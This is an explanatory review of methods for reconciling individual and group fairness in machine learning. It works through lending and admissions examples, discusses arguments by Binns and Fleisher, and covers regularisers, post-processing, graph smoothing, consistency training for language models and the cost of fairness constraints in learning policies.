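Their solution, which they call fair affirmative action, keeps parity between the groups and the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes the condition between groups. It works in three steps:

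1. Match each minority member at random with majority members, so that the matches cover the whole majority evenly and the total distance is as small as possible. Similar minority members must have similar matches.
2. Find the best individually fair policy for the majority alone, counting what it would cost the advertiser to treat the minority matches the same way.
3. Treat each minority member like a randomly drawn match.

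In the example, the 10 minority members with high scores match with high scorers in the majority. The other 90 each have an 8/9 probability of matching with a high scorer and so seeing the better offer. This raises the minority's overall rate of seeing the better offer to 90%.

This disadvantages the 90 majority members with low scores, who never see the better offer even though their credit is as good as that of the 90 minority members with low scores. Dwork and colleagues prove an upper bound on the policy's average violation of the Lipschitz condition between groups, taken over the minority. If the two credit levels are at distance 1, both the bound and the actual average are 0.8, so the guarantee is weak where the groups differ most.

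Unlike a simple quota, the matching pairs strong minority members with strong majority members where it can, so an advertiser can't meet the target by choosing the weakest minority members. Dwork and colleagues also suggest changing the metric as little as possible until the groups are close. This suits someone who, like the committee member who wanted to add six points, thinks the original metric misses potential that people had no chance to develop. Their paper leaves open how to handle several overlapping groups.

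### What joint methods have achieved

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 works that address both kinds of fairness and gives a short proof of why the two kinds conflict. Suppose a model's scores differ between two groups, and a developer changes the scores as little as possible until the groups match. At some score, the change must be different for each group. Two people from different groups who both had that score were at distance zero, but they now get different scores, which no value of L permits.

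They also cite research concluding that the two kinds of fairness are compatible only in trivial cases, which seems slightly too strong. For groups A and B, consider a policy whose approval chance peaks at a score of 0.60 and falls off evenly on both sides. It satisfies statistical parity exactly, because group B's scores are the mirror image of group A's around 0.60, and it can change gradually enough to meet the Lipschitz condition. No lender would want this policy, since it turns away the safest borrowers. If the chance of approval may never fall as the score rises, parity forces the lender to give everyone the same chance. A lender can therefore have any two of parity, equal treatment of equal scores, and a preference for better borrowers, but not all three.

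Most of the methods in the review add two penalties during training, one for gaps between groups and one for inconsistency between similar people. The developer varies the weights on the penalties to see which combinations of accuracy and fairness are possible. Benítez-Peña and colleagues report that this often reveals settings that improve both kinds of fairness. That is compatible with the proof, because a model that starts out unfair in both ways can improve on both before further gains in one require losses in the other. Other methods adjust a model after training. Small and colleagues, for example, applied continuous functions to a model's scores to equalise error rates between groups while keeping similar people's results close.

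The evidence that these methods would work in practice is limited. Nine of the 16 works used the Adult dataset of American census records, and few went beyond tabular data. Only one systematically compared the computation required with fairness and accuracy, and 56% had public code. There is little guidance on how to choose the weights, which is the main decision a lender or hospital would have to make.

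Most of the methods also need to know everyone's race, gender or other sensitive attribute. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that privacy law, rules for creditors and people's own reluctance often make this impossible. Only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta, for example. Individual fairness doesn't need this information unless the metric adjusts for group membership. But Wang and colleagues warn that enforcing individual fairness alone could widen gaps between groups, because the same rule may restrict predictions for some groups more than for others.

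### Group corrections and arbitrary decisions

Correcting a model for group fairness can also make individual decisions more arbitrary. In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed. The models were about equally accurate and mostly made the same prediction for each student. The researchers then applied a standard correction to each model to reduce the gap in error rates between two groups.

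The correction worked as intended, with a small loss of accuracy, but the corrected models gave consistent predictions for only about half of the students. For 20% of students, the prediction was close to a coin flip and depended on the random seed rather than the student's record. Many of the affected students had received the same prediction from every uncorrected model. An audit that measured only accuracy and group fairness would have recorded an improvement.

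Long and colleagues show that an extra requirement can increase disagreement between acceptable models, even when each has a single cut-off, although one would expect it to leave fewer acceptable models and so less disagreement. For example, the lender with groups A and B gains £20 or loses £30 on each loan, as before, so its one best cut-off is 0.60. Suppose a regulator now limits the gap to 10 percentage points and requires the same cut-off for everyone.

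| Cut-off | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (no limit on the gap) | 67% | 33% |
| 0.43 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.77 | 10% | 0% |

The cut-offs of 0.43 and 0.77 both meet the limit and earn the lender exactly the same profit. The lender had one best policy before the rule and now has two, which lead to opposite decisions for 90% of the applicants. If training arrives at one of them by chance, whether most applicants get a loan also depends on chance.

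To remedy this, Long and colleagues combine many corrected models into one. They prove that the probability of two such combinations disagreeing falls exponentially as the number of models grows. However, training all those models is expensive.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites the result as established but does not retest it. In the closest later work, Singh and Castillo searched among models of about equal accuracy for less discriminatory ones, then measured how arbitrary those models' predictions were. Their results do not settle whether correcting a model for group fairness makes its decisions more arbitrary.

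Arbitrariness can also be a group fairness problem. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives the example of women whose loan decisions depend more on the choice of model than men's do. Even if both groups had the same approval rate, women's outcomes would depend more on chance.

### Binns: the conflict is only apparent

Some researchers see the clash between the two kinds of fairness as a clash of principles. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that it comes from disagreement about which differences between people are deserved. The argument runs roughly as follows:

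1. Individual fairness rests on consistency, the rule that like cases be treated alike. Group fairness rests on egalitarianism, the view that people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose.
2. Consistency does not settle which features make two cases alike.
3. To settle that, someone has to decide which differences people are responsible for, and this is an egalitarian question.
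4. Once someone has answered it, they can express the answer through either an individual measure or a group measure.

So the conflict appears only when someone combines an individual measure that assumes one answer with a group measure that assumes another.

Binns illustrates the third step with two applicants who have the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language. A metric can treat that applicant as the more able one. The metric then compares individuals but already corrects for an unchosen disadvantage. For the fourth step, Binns pairs the measures like this:

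| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | similarity on unadjusted records | equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | similarity after adjusting for group | statistical parity |

Equal calibration means that people with the same score repay at the same rate in each group. Binns imagines a bank whose records show that women repay less often than men. If the bank finds that its clerks were more lenient with men who paid late, it should adjust the women's records or aim for equal approval rates. A man who then complains that a woman with a worse record got the loan is really disagreeing with the bank's account of how those records came about.

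The Earthmover theorem supports Binns in the simplest case, where injustice explains the whole 0.10 gap between groups A and B. Adding 0.10 to every score in group B makes the two groups' score distributions identical, so their Earthmover distance is zero. Every policy that is individually fair under the adjusted metric then satisfies statistical parity exactly. Benítez-Peña and colleagues' proof also no longer applies, because two people from different groups with the same unadjusted score are no longer at distance zero.

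The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because two measures can rest on the same assumption and still classify different decisions as fair. The lender can satisfy parity while approving the 20 worst applicants in a group, but doing so violates an individual measure, whatever anyone believes about injustice. A lender could also satisfy calibration by giving everyone in group B the group's average score of 0.55 while scoring group A individually. With a cut-off of 0.60, the lender would then refuse everyone in group B, including the third who are good risks. Binns shows that the two kinds of fairness can be compatible, but not that either can replace the other.

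A gap will also often fall between the two rows of the table, which Binns describes as the ends of a spectrum. If injustice explains 0.04 of the 0.10 gap, the bank can add 0.04 to the scores in group B. Neither statistical parity nor equal calibration fits this partial correction, so the bank would need a group measure that permits only part of the gap.

Binns accepts that decision-makers will find it hard to agree on such assumptions and that people may challenge their right to make them. In some cases, the right response may be not to use a learned model.

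### Fleisher: similar treatment does not define fairness

Some supporters of individual fairness define fairness as treating similar people similarly, and consider group measures a poor substitute. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives four reasons to reject this view, but would keep individual fairness as one tool among several. If a policy treats similar people similarly, that is evidence that it is fair, but other evidence, such as an unexpected gap between groups, can outweigh it.

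A policy can treat similar people similarly and still treat everyone badly. A college that rejects every applicant does this, and so does a court whose software adds the same unjustified amount to every defendant's risk score. Decision-makers' own goals can prevent some of these policies, since a college that wants students won't reject everyone, but a court may not mind if every score is too high. Requiring dissimilar people to get dissimilar treatment would rule out the college's policy but not the court's, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences unchanged. Comparing the scores with actual reoffending would reveal the error. Treating similar people similarly is therefore not enough for fairness, though it may still be one requirement.

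The next objection is that metrics learned from human judgements can inherit biases that the judges share. Averaging over a big enough panel largely cancels out the members' independent errors, but not a shared bias. Suppose every member overstates the distance between Black and white applicants by about 0.05. An average over 1,000 members will still be about 0.05 too high, and the policy may then treat equally qualified applicants differently. Ilvento's arbiter has no explicit biases, but Fleisher worries about biases that people don't know they have.

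Human judgement is unavoidable here, since people also choose which groups and statistics to compare. Moral philosophers have the same problem with intuitions, so they check them against general principles and revise whichever seems less secure. A similar check for a learned metric is to test it for gaps between groups, as Fleisher also recommends. This may reveal a shared bias that no single comparison would show. The test protects people only if someone investigates the gaps, because a gap alone does not show whether the metric or the world caused it.

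Fleisher's third objection is that a metric presupposes the moral judgements that a definition of fairness should supply. Suppose two universities use admissions software that takes account of race. The first university's software has learned to prefer white applicants because racism on campus makes Black students less likely to succeed there. The second university's software treats a Black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, because of possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Both universities satisfy the Lipschitz condition under a suitable metric. We can explain what is wrong with the first university's metric only if we already know something about fairness.

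The most promising reply concedes that individual fairness doesn't define fairness. A metric can still combine many separate judgements about what is relevant and apply them consistently to people whom nobody has compared. For example, an admissions office might agree that family wealth shouldn't count but fail to notice that its software scores one applicant 0.9 and a poorer but otherwise similar applicant 0.7, a difference that the Lipschitz condition would flag.

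Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, extends the objection. If an algorithm chooses the features that make people similar, that algorithm may also be unfair, and testing it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and so on. Eva prefers a group criterion called base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their actual rates. In group A, 65% of applicants repay, compared with 55% in group B, so the groups' average scores should differ by 0.10. Base rate tracking needs no similarity metric, and Eva argues that, combined with other group criteria, it detects unfairness at least as well as the Lipschitz condition.

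That seems doubtful for unfairness within a group. Suppose two women would both repay, but one has an excellent file and a score of 0.90, while the other has a weak file and a score of 0.50. If a lender swaps their scores, the average score for women stays the same, and so do their approval rate, error rates and calibration. These figures depend only on how many women have each combination of score and repayment outcome. Comparing the two women's files and scores would reveal the swap. Base rates can also reflect injustice, as in Binns's example of the lenient clerks, so Eva's criterion doesn't avoid moral judgement either.

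Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. In his example, an admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. They have the same grades, and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee still can't decide between her and Bridget, although it would clearly prefer Claire with 1320 to Claire with 1300.

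Fleisher infers that Bridget is almost no distance from both versions of Claire, while the two versions are noticeably further from each other. This is impossible under any metric, because if Bridget is 0.01 from each version, the triangle inequality means the two versions can be at most 0.02 apart. Dropping the triangle inequality from the definition of distance wouldn't help, because differences between the policy's probabilities satisfy it anyway. If Bridget's chance of admission is within 0.01 of Claire's before and after the retake, Claire's chance can't have changed by more than 0.02.

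That may be an acceptable drawback when the improvement is 20 points. It is harder to accept if the committee would still be undecided when Claire scored 1400, since the university would then have to ignore almost all of a 100-point improvement. Fleisher considers replacing the distances with a rougher ranking of who is similar to whom, but this would rank Bridget and both versions of Claire as tied and give weaker protection.

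A better reply is that being undecided between two people need not mean they are similar. Bridget and Claire are quite different, and a metric can put them 0.30 apart while keeping the two versions of Claire 0.05 apart. The committee may still give Bridget and Claire equal chances, because the Lipschitz condition never requires unequal ones. But it could also favour either of them by up to 30 percentage points for no good reason without breaking the condition.

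## Training and correcting models for consistency

After choosing a similarity metric, a lender still has to make its model's decisions consistent with it. The linear program of Dwork and colleagues sets every applicant's chances directly, but it needs a limit for each pair of people, and most lenders want a model that can score anyone who applies. Developers therefore usually penalise inconsistency instead of forbidding it, by adding a penalty term, or regulariser, to the quantity that training already minimises.

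### A price on inconsistency

The standard penalty compares people two at a time. The model minimises

ordinary loss + λ × Σ w(i, j) × (f(i) − f(j))², summed over all pairs,

where f(i) is person i's score and w(i, j) is the weight of the pair, which is high for similar people and zero for people who are not similar. The developer chooses λ. At λ = 0 the model trains as usual, and the higher λ is, the more accuracy the model gives up to bring similar people's scores together. Similar penalties exist for teams of software agents, where they discourage unequal treatment of identical agents.

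Suppose two similar applicants would get scores of 0.9 and 0.3 without the penalty. If the ordinary loss is the squared distance from those scores and the pair has a weight of 1, the model minimises

(f₁ − 0.9)² + (f₂ − 0.3)² + λ(f₁ − f₂)².

Setting both derivatives to zero shows that the average of the two scores stays at 0.6 and the gap between them becomes 0.6/(1 + 2λ).

| λ | First applicant | Second applicant | Decisions with cut-off 0.65 | Decisions with cut-off 0.55 |
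|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | approve, refuse | approve, refuse |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | approve, refuse | approve, refuse |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.56 | refuse both | approve both |

At λ = 1 the penalty has removed two-thirds of the gap without changing either decision, so consistent scores don't guarantee consistent decisions.

At λ = 3 and a cut-off of 0.65, the lender treats the two applicants alike by refusing both, so the first has lost a loan and the second has gained nothing. With a cut-off of 0.55, the same scores would have given both applicants loans. The penalty is the same in either case because it depends only on the gap between the scores. A lender that wants consistency without making anyone worse off has to check who gained and who lost, and perhaps move the cut-off.

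The shape of the penalty also affects whether a gap can close completely. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) uses the average absolute gap between neighbours instead of the squared gap. In the example, an absolute penalty would shrink the gap to 0.6 − λ, so it would reach zero at λ = 0.6, whereas the squared penalty never quite closes it. The paper deals with applicants who change their files to get a better decision, partly by imitating their peers. It measures the gaps on the altered files because the lender will base its decisions on those.

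### Changing the data

Developers can apply a penalty during training, change the data beforehand or adjust the scores afterwards. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a review of 341 studies on reducing bias. Of these, 212 changed the training, 123 changed the data and 56 changed the outputs, with some studies counted more than once.

iFlipper, a method from 2023, changes the training data by flipping some labels so that fewer similar people have opposite ones. If one of two near-identical borrowers repaid and the other defaulted, it may record both as having repaid or both as having defaulted. As with the label cleaning that Haghighat and colleagues tried, the drawback is that the original label may have been correct.

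Another way is to remove information. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, Zhao and Ng (2026) do this before training any model by computing the average file for each sensitive group, finding the directions in which these averages differ, and deleting those directions from everyone's data. If the average man's file differed from the average woman's only in hours worked, this step would delete hours worked. That would prevent the model from using the difference against women, but also from using hours worked to tell two women apart.

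A developer can train any kind of model on the modified data. But the model can still give two similar people very different scores, so changing the data is often only a first step.

### Searching for unfair comparisons

An early way to change the training itself, which researchers still use as a benchmark, comes from Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. It imitates a correspondence study, in which an investigator sends out CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compares the replies. The algorithm automates the investigator:

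1. Take a batch of training cases.
2. For each person, search for the altered file that maximises loss − c × d², where the loss is the model's error on the altered file, d is the distance from the original file and c is a price.
3. Raise the price if the average alteration was larger than the developer allows, and lower it if it was smaller.
4. Adjust the model so that it does better on the altered files, then start again with a new batch.

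Suppose a candidate is recorded as suitable, and the model gives the CV a score of 0.8 under one name and 0.5 under another. The metric ignores names, so changing the name carries no penalty, and it raises the usual logarithmic loss from 0.22 to 0.69. Deleting the candidate's degree might raise the loss further, but the penalty would outweigh the increase. The search therefore selects the CV with the second name, and the model learns to score that version higher. Because the algorithm generates altered CVs, it can find unfair treatment that no pair of real applicants would reveal.

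The search compares the model's output on the altered file with the original person's recorded outcome, not just with the model's output on the original file. A model can't pass by rejecting everyone, because it would be wrong about all the suitable candidates. This is an advantage over penalizing gaps between outputs, but the model also learns to reproduce any injustice in the recorded outcomes.

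Yurochkin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method finds a model that is accurate and fair on average across many people, if the chosen family of models contains one. They acknowledge that their test detects only aggregate violations, so a model could treat a few people very badly and still pass.

### Smoothing the scores afterwards

Retraining a large model is expensive, and a company that rents one from a supplier may not be able to retrain it. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) corrects a model's scores without changing the model. The method needs only the scores and a graph in which lines connect similar people. The lines can come from human judges who mark pairs as similar, or from a metric, in which case closer people get heavier lines and people beyond a chosen distance get none.

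The method minimises the squared changes to the scores plus λ times the pairwise penalty. For a large population, the algorithm updates one person at a time:

new score = (original score + λ × weighted sum of neighbours' current scores) / (1 + λ × sum of the weights).

With λ = 1, the two applicants from before end up at 0.7 and 0.5. These scores are stable, because (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 and (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5.

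Petersen and colleagues score a newcomer by keeping everyone else's score fixed and applying the formula once. A newcomer with an original score of 0.4 who resembles both applicants, whose scores stay at 0.7 and 0.5, gets (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.53. If the lender had smoothed all three together, the two applicants would have scored 0.625 and 0.475, and the newcomer 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.65, the first applicant gets a loan if the lender processes the newcomer later but is refused if it processes all three together, which would be hard to explain to the applicant.

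The method limits the gap in scores only between connected people, while the original Lipschitz condition also limits it between people who are quite different. Petersen and colleagues tested a version that changed the scores as little as possible to meet the full condition. It was slow, and limiting the gaps between dissimilar people pushed the scores far from the originals. Smoothing reduced bias more and kept more accuracy. It also reduced bias in text classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model, while preserving their accuracy.

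In one example, a model shows an advertisement for a Python programming job to Charlie and Dave but not to Alice, who has the same qualifications as Charlie. Smoothing the decisions helps Alice by showing her the advertisement too. This works because showing it to one more person costs the employer very little. If the employer had only two interviews to offer, giving one to Alice would mean taking one from Charlie or Dave.

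### Comparing people with their neighbourhood

A list of inconsistent pairs doesn't say which person in each pair has the odd score. Zhao and Ng therefore compare each person with the average of their neighbours:

residual of person i = f(i) − Σ P(i, j) × f(j),

where the weights P(i, j) add up to 1 and are larger for closer people. An applicant who scores 0.4 when similar applicants average 0.7 has a residual of −0.3, and the lender knows whose file to look at again. In training, the penalty is λ times the average squared residual.

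If every pair of neighbours satisfies the Lipschitz condition, all the residuals are small, but the reverse is not true. Zhao and Ng give the example of a person at 0.5 with one neighbour at 0 and another at 1. The person's residual is zero, even though they are 0.5 away from each neighbour.

They tested the penalty with small neural networks on seven datasets, two of which involve yes-or-no predictions. On the Adult census records, the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and on COMPAS, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They measured consistency as the average share of a person's five nearest neighbours who get the same yes-or-no prediction as that person.

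| | Adult, no penalty | Adult, strongest penalty | COMPAS, no penalty | COMPAS, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.618 |
| Consistency | 89.3% | 94.7% | 88.0% | 99.0% |
| Average gap in score between neighbours | 0.262 | 0.197 | 0.280 | 0.089 |

The penalty halved the disagreement between neighbours on the Adult dataset with almost no loss in predictive performance. On COMPAS, it nearly eliminated disagreement, but the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. A weaker penalty gave a better trade-off on COMPAS, with a consistency of 93.9% and an AUC of 0.661.

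Measuring the gaps between neighbours' scores is a useful check because opposite gaps can't cancel out. These gaps fell, so the improvement is real. But on COMPAS, neighbours' scores still differed by 0.089 on average, even though the average residual fell from 0.100 to 0.0002. This suggests that many of the remaining differences cancelled out in the average residual.

Zhao and Ng also compared several methods on the Adult dataset. They set the strengths of the two penalties so that roughly the same number of people had large residuals as under a 2020 successor to the adversarial search. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else.

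| Method | Balanced accuracy | People with a residual above 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, three settings | 74.8% to 75.8% | 55% to 56% |
| Adversarial search (2019) | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Its 2020 successor | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| Pairwise penalty | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| Neighbourhood penalty | 73.7% | 18.1% |

The two penalties perform almost equally well, and both appear to perform better than the 2020 method. The comparison probably understates how well the adversarial search works, because Zhao and Ng had already removed the differences between sensitive groups that the search is meant to find in the data. They also judged every method by the residual, which only the neighbourhood penalty directly minimises.

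A weak penalty can improve accuracy because it stops a model from fitting noise in its training data. On a dataset of employee salaries, a weak neighbourhood penalty cut the typical prediction error by 3% and the gap between neighbours by 11%. The weakest pairwise penalty tested cut the gap by 60% but doubled the error.

The results on small datasets varied more. For 432 people released from prison, a strong penalty improved how well the model ranked them by how soon they would be arrested again, from 0.56 to 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. For 481 heart patients, the same penalty reduced how well the model ranked them by risk of death, from 0.67 to 0.54. These are averages over five repetitions. A hospital couldn't have predicted which result it would get, so it would have to test the penalty on its own records.

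A developer can also focus the penalty on the people with the largest residuals. On the salary data, this reduced the share of employees with a residual above 0.05 from 7.6% to 1.3%, but raised the average error by a third. That seems like a large increase to accept for salary predictions, though it might be justified where a single odd decision does serious harm.

### Who counts as a neighbour

Every residual depends on the radius within which people count as neighbours. Zhao and Ng widened this radius on the Adult dataset so that it connected a quarter of all pairs instead of a twentieth. The average residual rose from 0.15 to 0.22, while balanced accuracy fell by less than a point. Most of the rise in the residual probably comes from comparing people with others who are less like them.

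A small radius has the opposite problem because it leaves some people with no neighbours. Their residual is automatically zero, so they appear to be treated perfectly. This affected 1.5% of people in the Adult test but 25% of the heart patients. A model has the least evidence about patients with unusual records, and a hospital would learn nothing about them from this kind of audit.

Zhao and Ng also found that two reasonable measures can identify different people as inconsistently treated. One person in the Adult data had a score of 0.9999 and the same yes-or-no prediction as all five nearest neighbours, but a larger residual than 99.7% of people. Another had a score of 0.04 and the opposite prediction from all five nearest neighbours, but one of the smallest residuals in the data. On COMPAS, the two measures' rankings of people were almost unrelated at many settings. Both measures can therefore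 improve on average and still give conflicting results for an applicant who complains.

### Spreading scores through a graph

*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) treats smoothing like the spread of heat. At each step, every person's score moves a little towards the scores of the people they are connected to. If each step closes a fifth of the gap between the two applicants at 0.9 and 0.3, their scores are 0.84 and 0.36 after one step and about 0.70 and 0.50 after five. The number of steps therefore controls the amount of smoothing, much as λ does.

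The graph determines which kind of fairness the process promotes. Connecting each person to their nearest neighbours brings similar people's scores together. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues bring groups' scores together by adding an artificial member for each group, connecting it to everyone in the group, and connecting the artificial members to each other. A developer can also combine the two graphs.

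For a linear model, smoothing people's data before scoring gives the same result as smoothing their scores afterwards, apart from a constant. Smoothing the scores takes less computation, because each person has only one score but may have hundreds of recorded characteristics.

Tests of the method used logistic regression, a simple linear model, on Adult, COMPAS and 1,000 German credit records. Inconsistency is the average distance between a person's prediction and the average prediction for their five nearest neighbours. The group gap is the difference in favourable predictions by age in the German data, by race in COMPAS and by gender in Adult. The figures compare plain logistic regression with the nearest-neighbour graph method.

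| | Accuracy | Inconsistency | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 79.3% → 77.6% | 34.9 → 30.4 | 26.3 → 13.1 |
| COMPAS | 95.5% → 95.0% | 6.2 → 6.0 | 10.0 → 10.6 |
| Adult | 80.5% → 80.9% | 7.3 → 16.8 | 6.6 → 14.1 |

On the German data, the method reduced both kinds of unfairness and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. On Adult, it more than doubled the inconsistency, even though it is designed to make neighbours' predictions more alike. Only the German data support the conclusion of Pérez-Peralta and colleagues that consistency improved with every graph.

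Each model's settings were chosen to maximise accuracy minus both the group gap and inconsistency. On this measure, the nearest-neighbour graph scores higher than plain logistic regression on the German records (34 against 18), about the same on COMPAS (78 against 79) and much lower on Adult (50 against 67).

A different graph, which connects everyone within a fixed distance, did reduce inconsistency on Adult to 3.4, but accuracy fell to 73.8%. Because only a quarter of the people in that dataset have a high income, predicting a low income for everyone would have been right about 75% of the time and perfectly consistent.

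The COMPAS figures should also be read with caution. The 95% accuracy is far above the 68% that Shah reached with COMPAS records, and Zhao and Ng's model ranked defendants only moderately well. The data may have included information that reveals whether someone reoffended. If so, the test shows little about predictions a court could make in advance.

### Training language models to give the same answer

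Priest tried to make language models' decisions more consistent, for example by taking a majority vote over several wordings of a complaint, but these remedies barely helped. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta tried changing the model itself.

Group relative policy optimisation is a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced for mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

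Prabhune and colleagues used pairs of questions about jobs and investments that differed only in whether the person was male or female. The model wrote three answers to each version. Part of the reward was for informative answers and part was for equally informative answers to both versions. They measured information by Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v),

where p(v) is the share of the text that consists of symbol v. A text that uses many different symbols about equally often has high entropy.

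They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta. On job questions, the average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. On investment questions, the gap shrank from 0.21 to 0.03. Neither gap was statistically significant before training (p = 0.07 and p = 0.16). Of the 51 individual questions they list, 3 showed a significant difference before training and 2 did afterwards, and chance alone would produce 2 or 3.

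Entropy is also a poor measure of whether two people got the same advice. "Buy shares, not bonds" and "buy bonds, not shares" contain the same words, so they have the same entropy. A model could give every man the first answer and every woman the second and still get a perfect consistency score.

The experiment tested only advice to people. A lender could adapt the method to decisions about people by rewarding the model for correct decisions and for reaching the same decision on two wordings of one application.

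### Judging similar cases together

Developers can also ask for consistency in the prompt. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave medical exam questions in pairs to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They used a second model to measure similarity between questions and paired each question with its nearest neighbour. They prompted Qwen3-14B to pick out the decisive clinical features, score each possible answer, and give similar scores to similar cases unless there was a clear clinical reason not to.

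In one pair, women aged 43 and 48 each have severe liver damage after an operation abroad. The model treated the age difference as irrelevant and correctly identified the anaesthetic as the cause in both cases. When a question appeared in several pairs and got conflicting answers, the model reviewed it and kept the answer with the higher stated confidence.

Accuracy on 1,273 questions rose to 84%, from 68% with one question at a time. This is a big improvement, but Wang and colleagues changed several things at once, and the longer instructions, the list of clinical features or the extra review could explain much of it. Testing the same instructions with one question at a time would help separate these effects, as would testing randomly chosen pairs.

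The paper does not measure whether similar questions got more consistent answers, and it reports that the results are not always stable. The Lipschitz condition was only an instruction, and nothing forced the model's scores to obey it. Similar questions also don't always have the same answer. In another of the paper's pairs, both questions concern the same study, but one is about why a standard error is large and the other is about which statistical test to use.

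This test used exam answers, and no patient's or applicant's treatment depended on the result. If a lender judged loan applications this way, each applicant's result could depend on which other application was paired with theirs. The lender could check for this by judging the same application alongside several others and counting how often the decision changed.

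## What consistency costs a policy that learns from its own decisions

A lender that trains a model on old records can check it for consistency before using it. A lender entering a new market has no records, so it has to learn who repays by making loans. Its early applicants have the same claim to consistent treatment as later ones, but the lender decides on their applications when it knows least about who will repay.

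### Learning from its own loans

This is a contextual bandit problem, in which cases arrive one by one and the lender sees only the result of the action it chose. Too much pessimism is therefore much harder to correct than too much optimism. If the lender is too optimistic about people with irregular incomes, it lends to them and sees the defaults. If it is too pessimistic, it refuses them all and never learns how many would have repaid. To find out, the lender has to explore, which means sometimes lending to people who look like slightly bad risks.

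Researchers measure the reward a policy loses while learning by its regret, the difference between its total reward and that of the best permitted policy. If the best permitted policy would earn £3.98 per applicant and the lender earns an average of £3.50 on its first 1,000 applicants, the lender's regret is £480. If regret grows in proportion to the number of applicants, the lender never gets closer to the best policy. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per applicant shrinks towards zero.

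Xue and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that obeys the Lipschitz condition, so their regret excludes the reward lost by imposing the condition. A lender that wants to be consistent loses that reward on every applicant for as long as it operates, with additional losses from regret while it learns.

### The price of a gradual cut-off

In their model, each of two actions has an expected reward that is a weighted sum of the person's recorded characteristics. The two rewards are equal along a boundary. For the lender that gains £20 if a loan is repaid and loses £30 if it isn't, that boundary is a repayment chance of 0.60. The best fair policy randomises only for people within 1/L of the boundary, so it can lose money only on them.

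If applicants' repayment chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a sharp cut-off at 0.60 earns the lender an average of £4 per applicant, counting those it refuses. The straight-line policy for L = 10 reduces that average by 50/(24 × 10²), or about £0.021, which is 0.5% of the profit.

| L | Approval chance rises from 0 to 1 between | Cost per applicant | Share of best profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.575 and 0.625 | 0.5p | 0.1% |
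| 10 | 0.55 and 0.65 | 2.1p | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.50 and 0.70 | 8.3p | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.35 and 0.85 | 52p | 13% |

Halving L quadruples the cost. At L = 10, about 2.5% of applicants get the opposite of the lender's preferred decision, at an average cost of 83 pence each. At L = 5, the range in which the lender randomises is twice as wide, so twice as many decisions change. They are also twice as far from the cut-off on average, so each costs twice as much.

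The pattern does not hold when L is very small. At L = 1 the straight line would have to run from a repayment chance of 0.10 to 1.10, but a repayment chance cannot exceed 1. The lender's best policy instead raises the chance of approval from 0 for applicants with a repayment chance of 0.20 to 0.80 for those with a repayment chance of 1.00. This costs £1.87 per applicant, nearly half the profit. At L = 0 everyone must have the same chance of approval. Lending to the average applicant would lose £5, so the lender refuses everyone and earns nothing.

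Xue and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any number of characteristics. Once L is large enough, the reward lost to the constraint lies between two fixed multiples of 1/L². They assume that people are spread over every combination of characteristics and that the boundary runs well inside that range. When L is close to zero, loosening the constraint helps little, because the reward rises at most in proportion to L.

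The cost is only 0.5% because most applicants are nowhere near the cut-off. Suppose another company has already screened out the clear cases, and everyone who reaches the lender has a repayment chance between 0.55 and 0.65. The sharp cut-off then earns only 62.5 pence per applicant, and the same gradual policy reduces that by 20.8 pence, or a third.

### Learning the best gradual policy

The lender in these examples already knows everyone's chance of repaying. For a learner that knows neither the rewards nor who will apply, Xue and colleagues propose an algorithm that works as follows:

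1. Give every early applicant a 50% chance of each action. This phase lasted for 1,244 of 32,768 cases in their longest experiments.
2. Estimate from the results how each action's reward depends on the recorded characteristics.
3. Set a chance for every past applicant with the usual linear program, using the estimated rewards in place of known ones.
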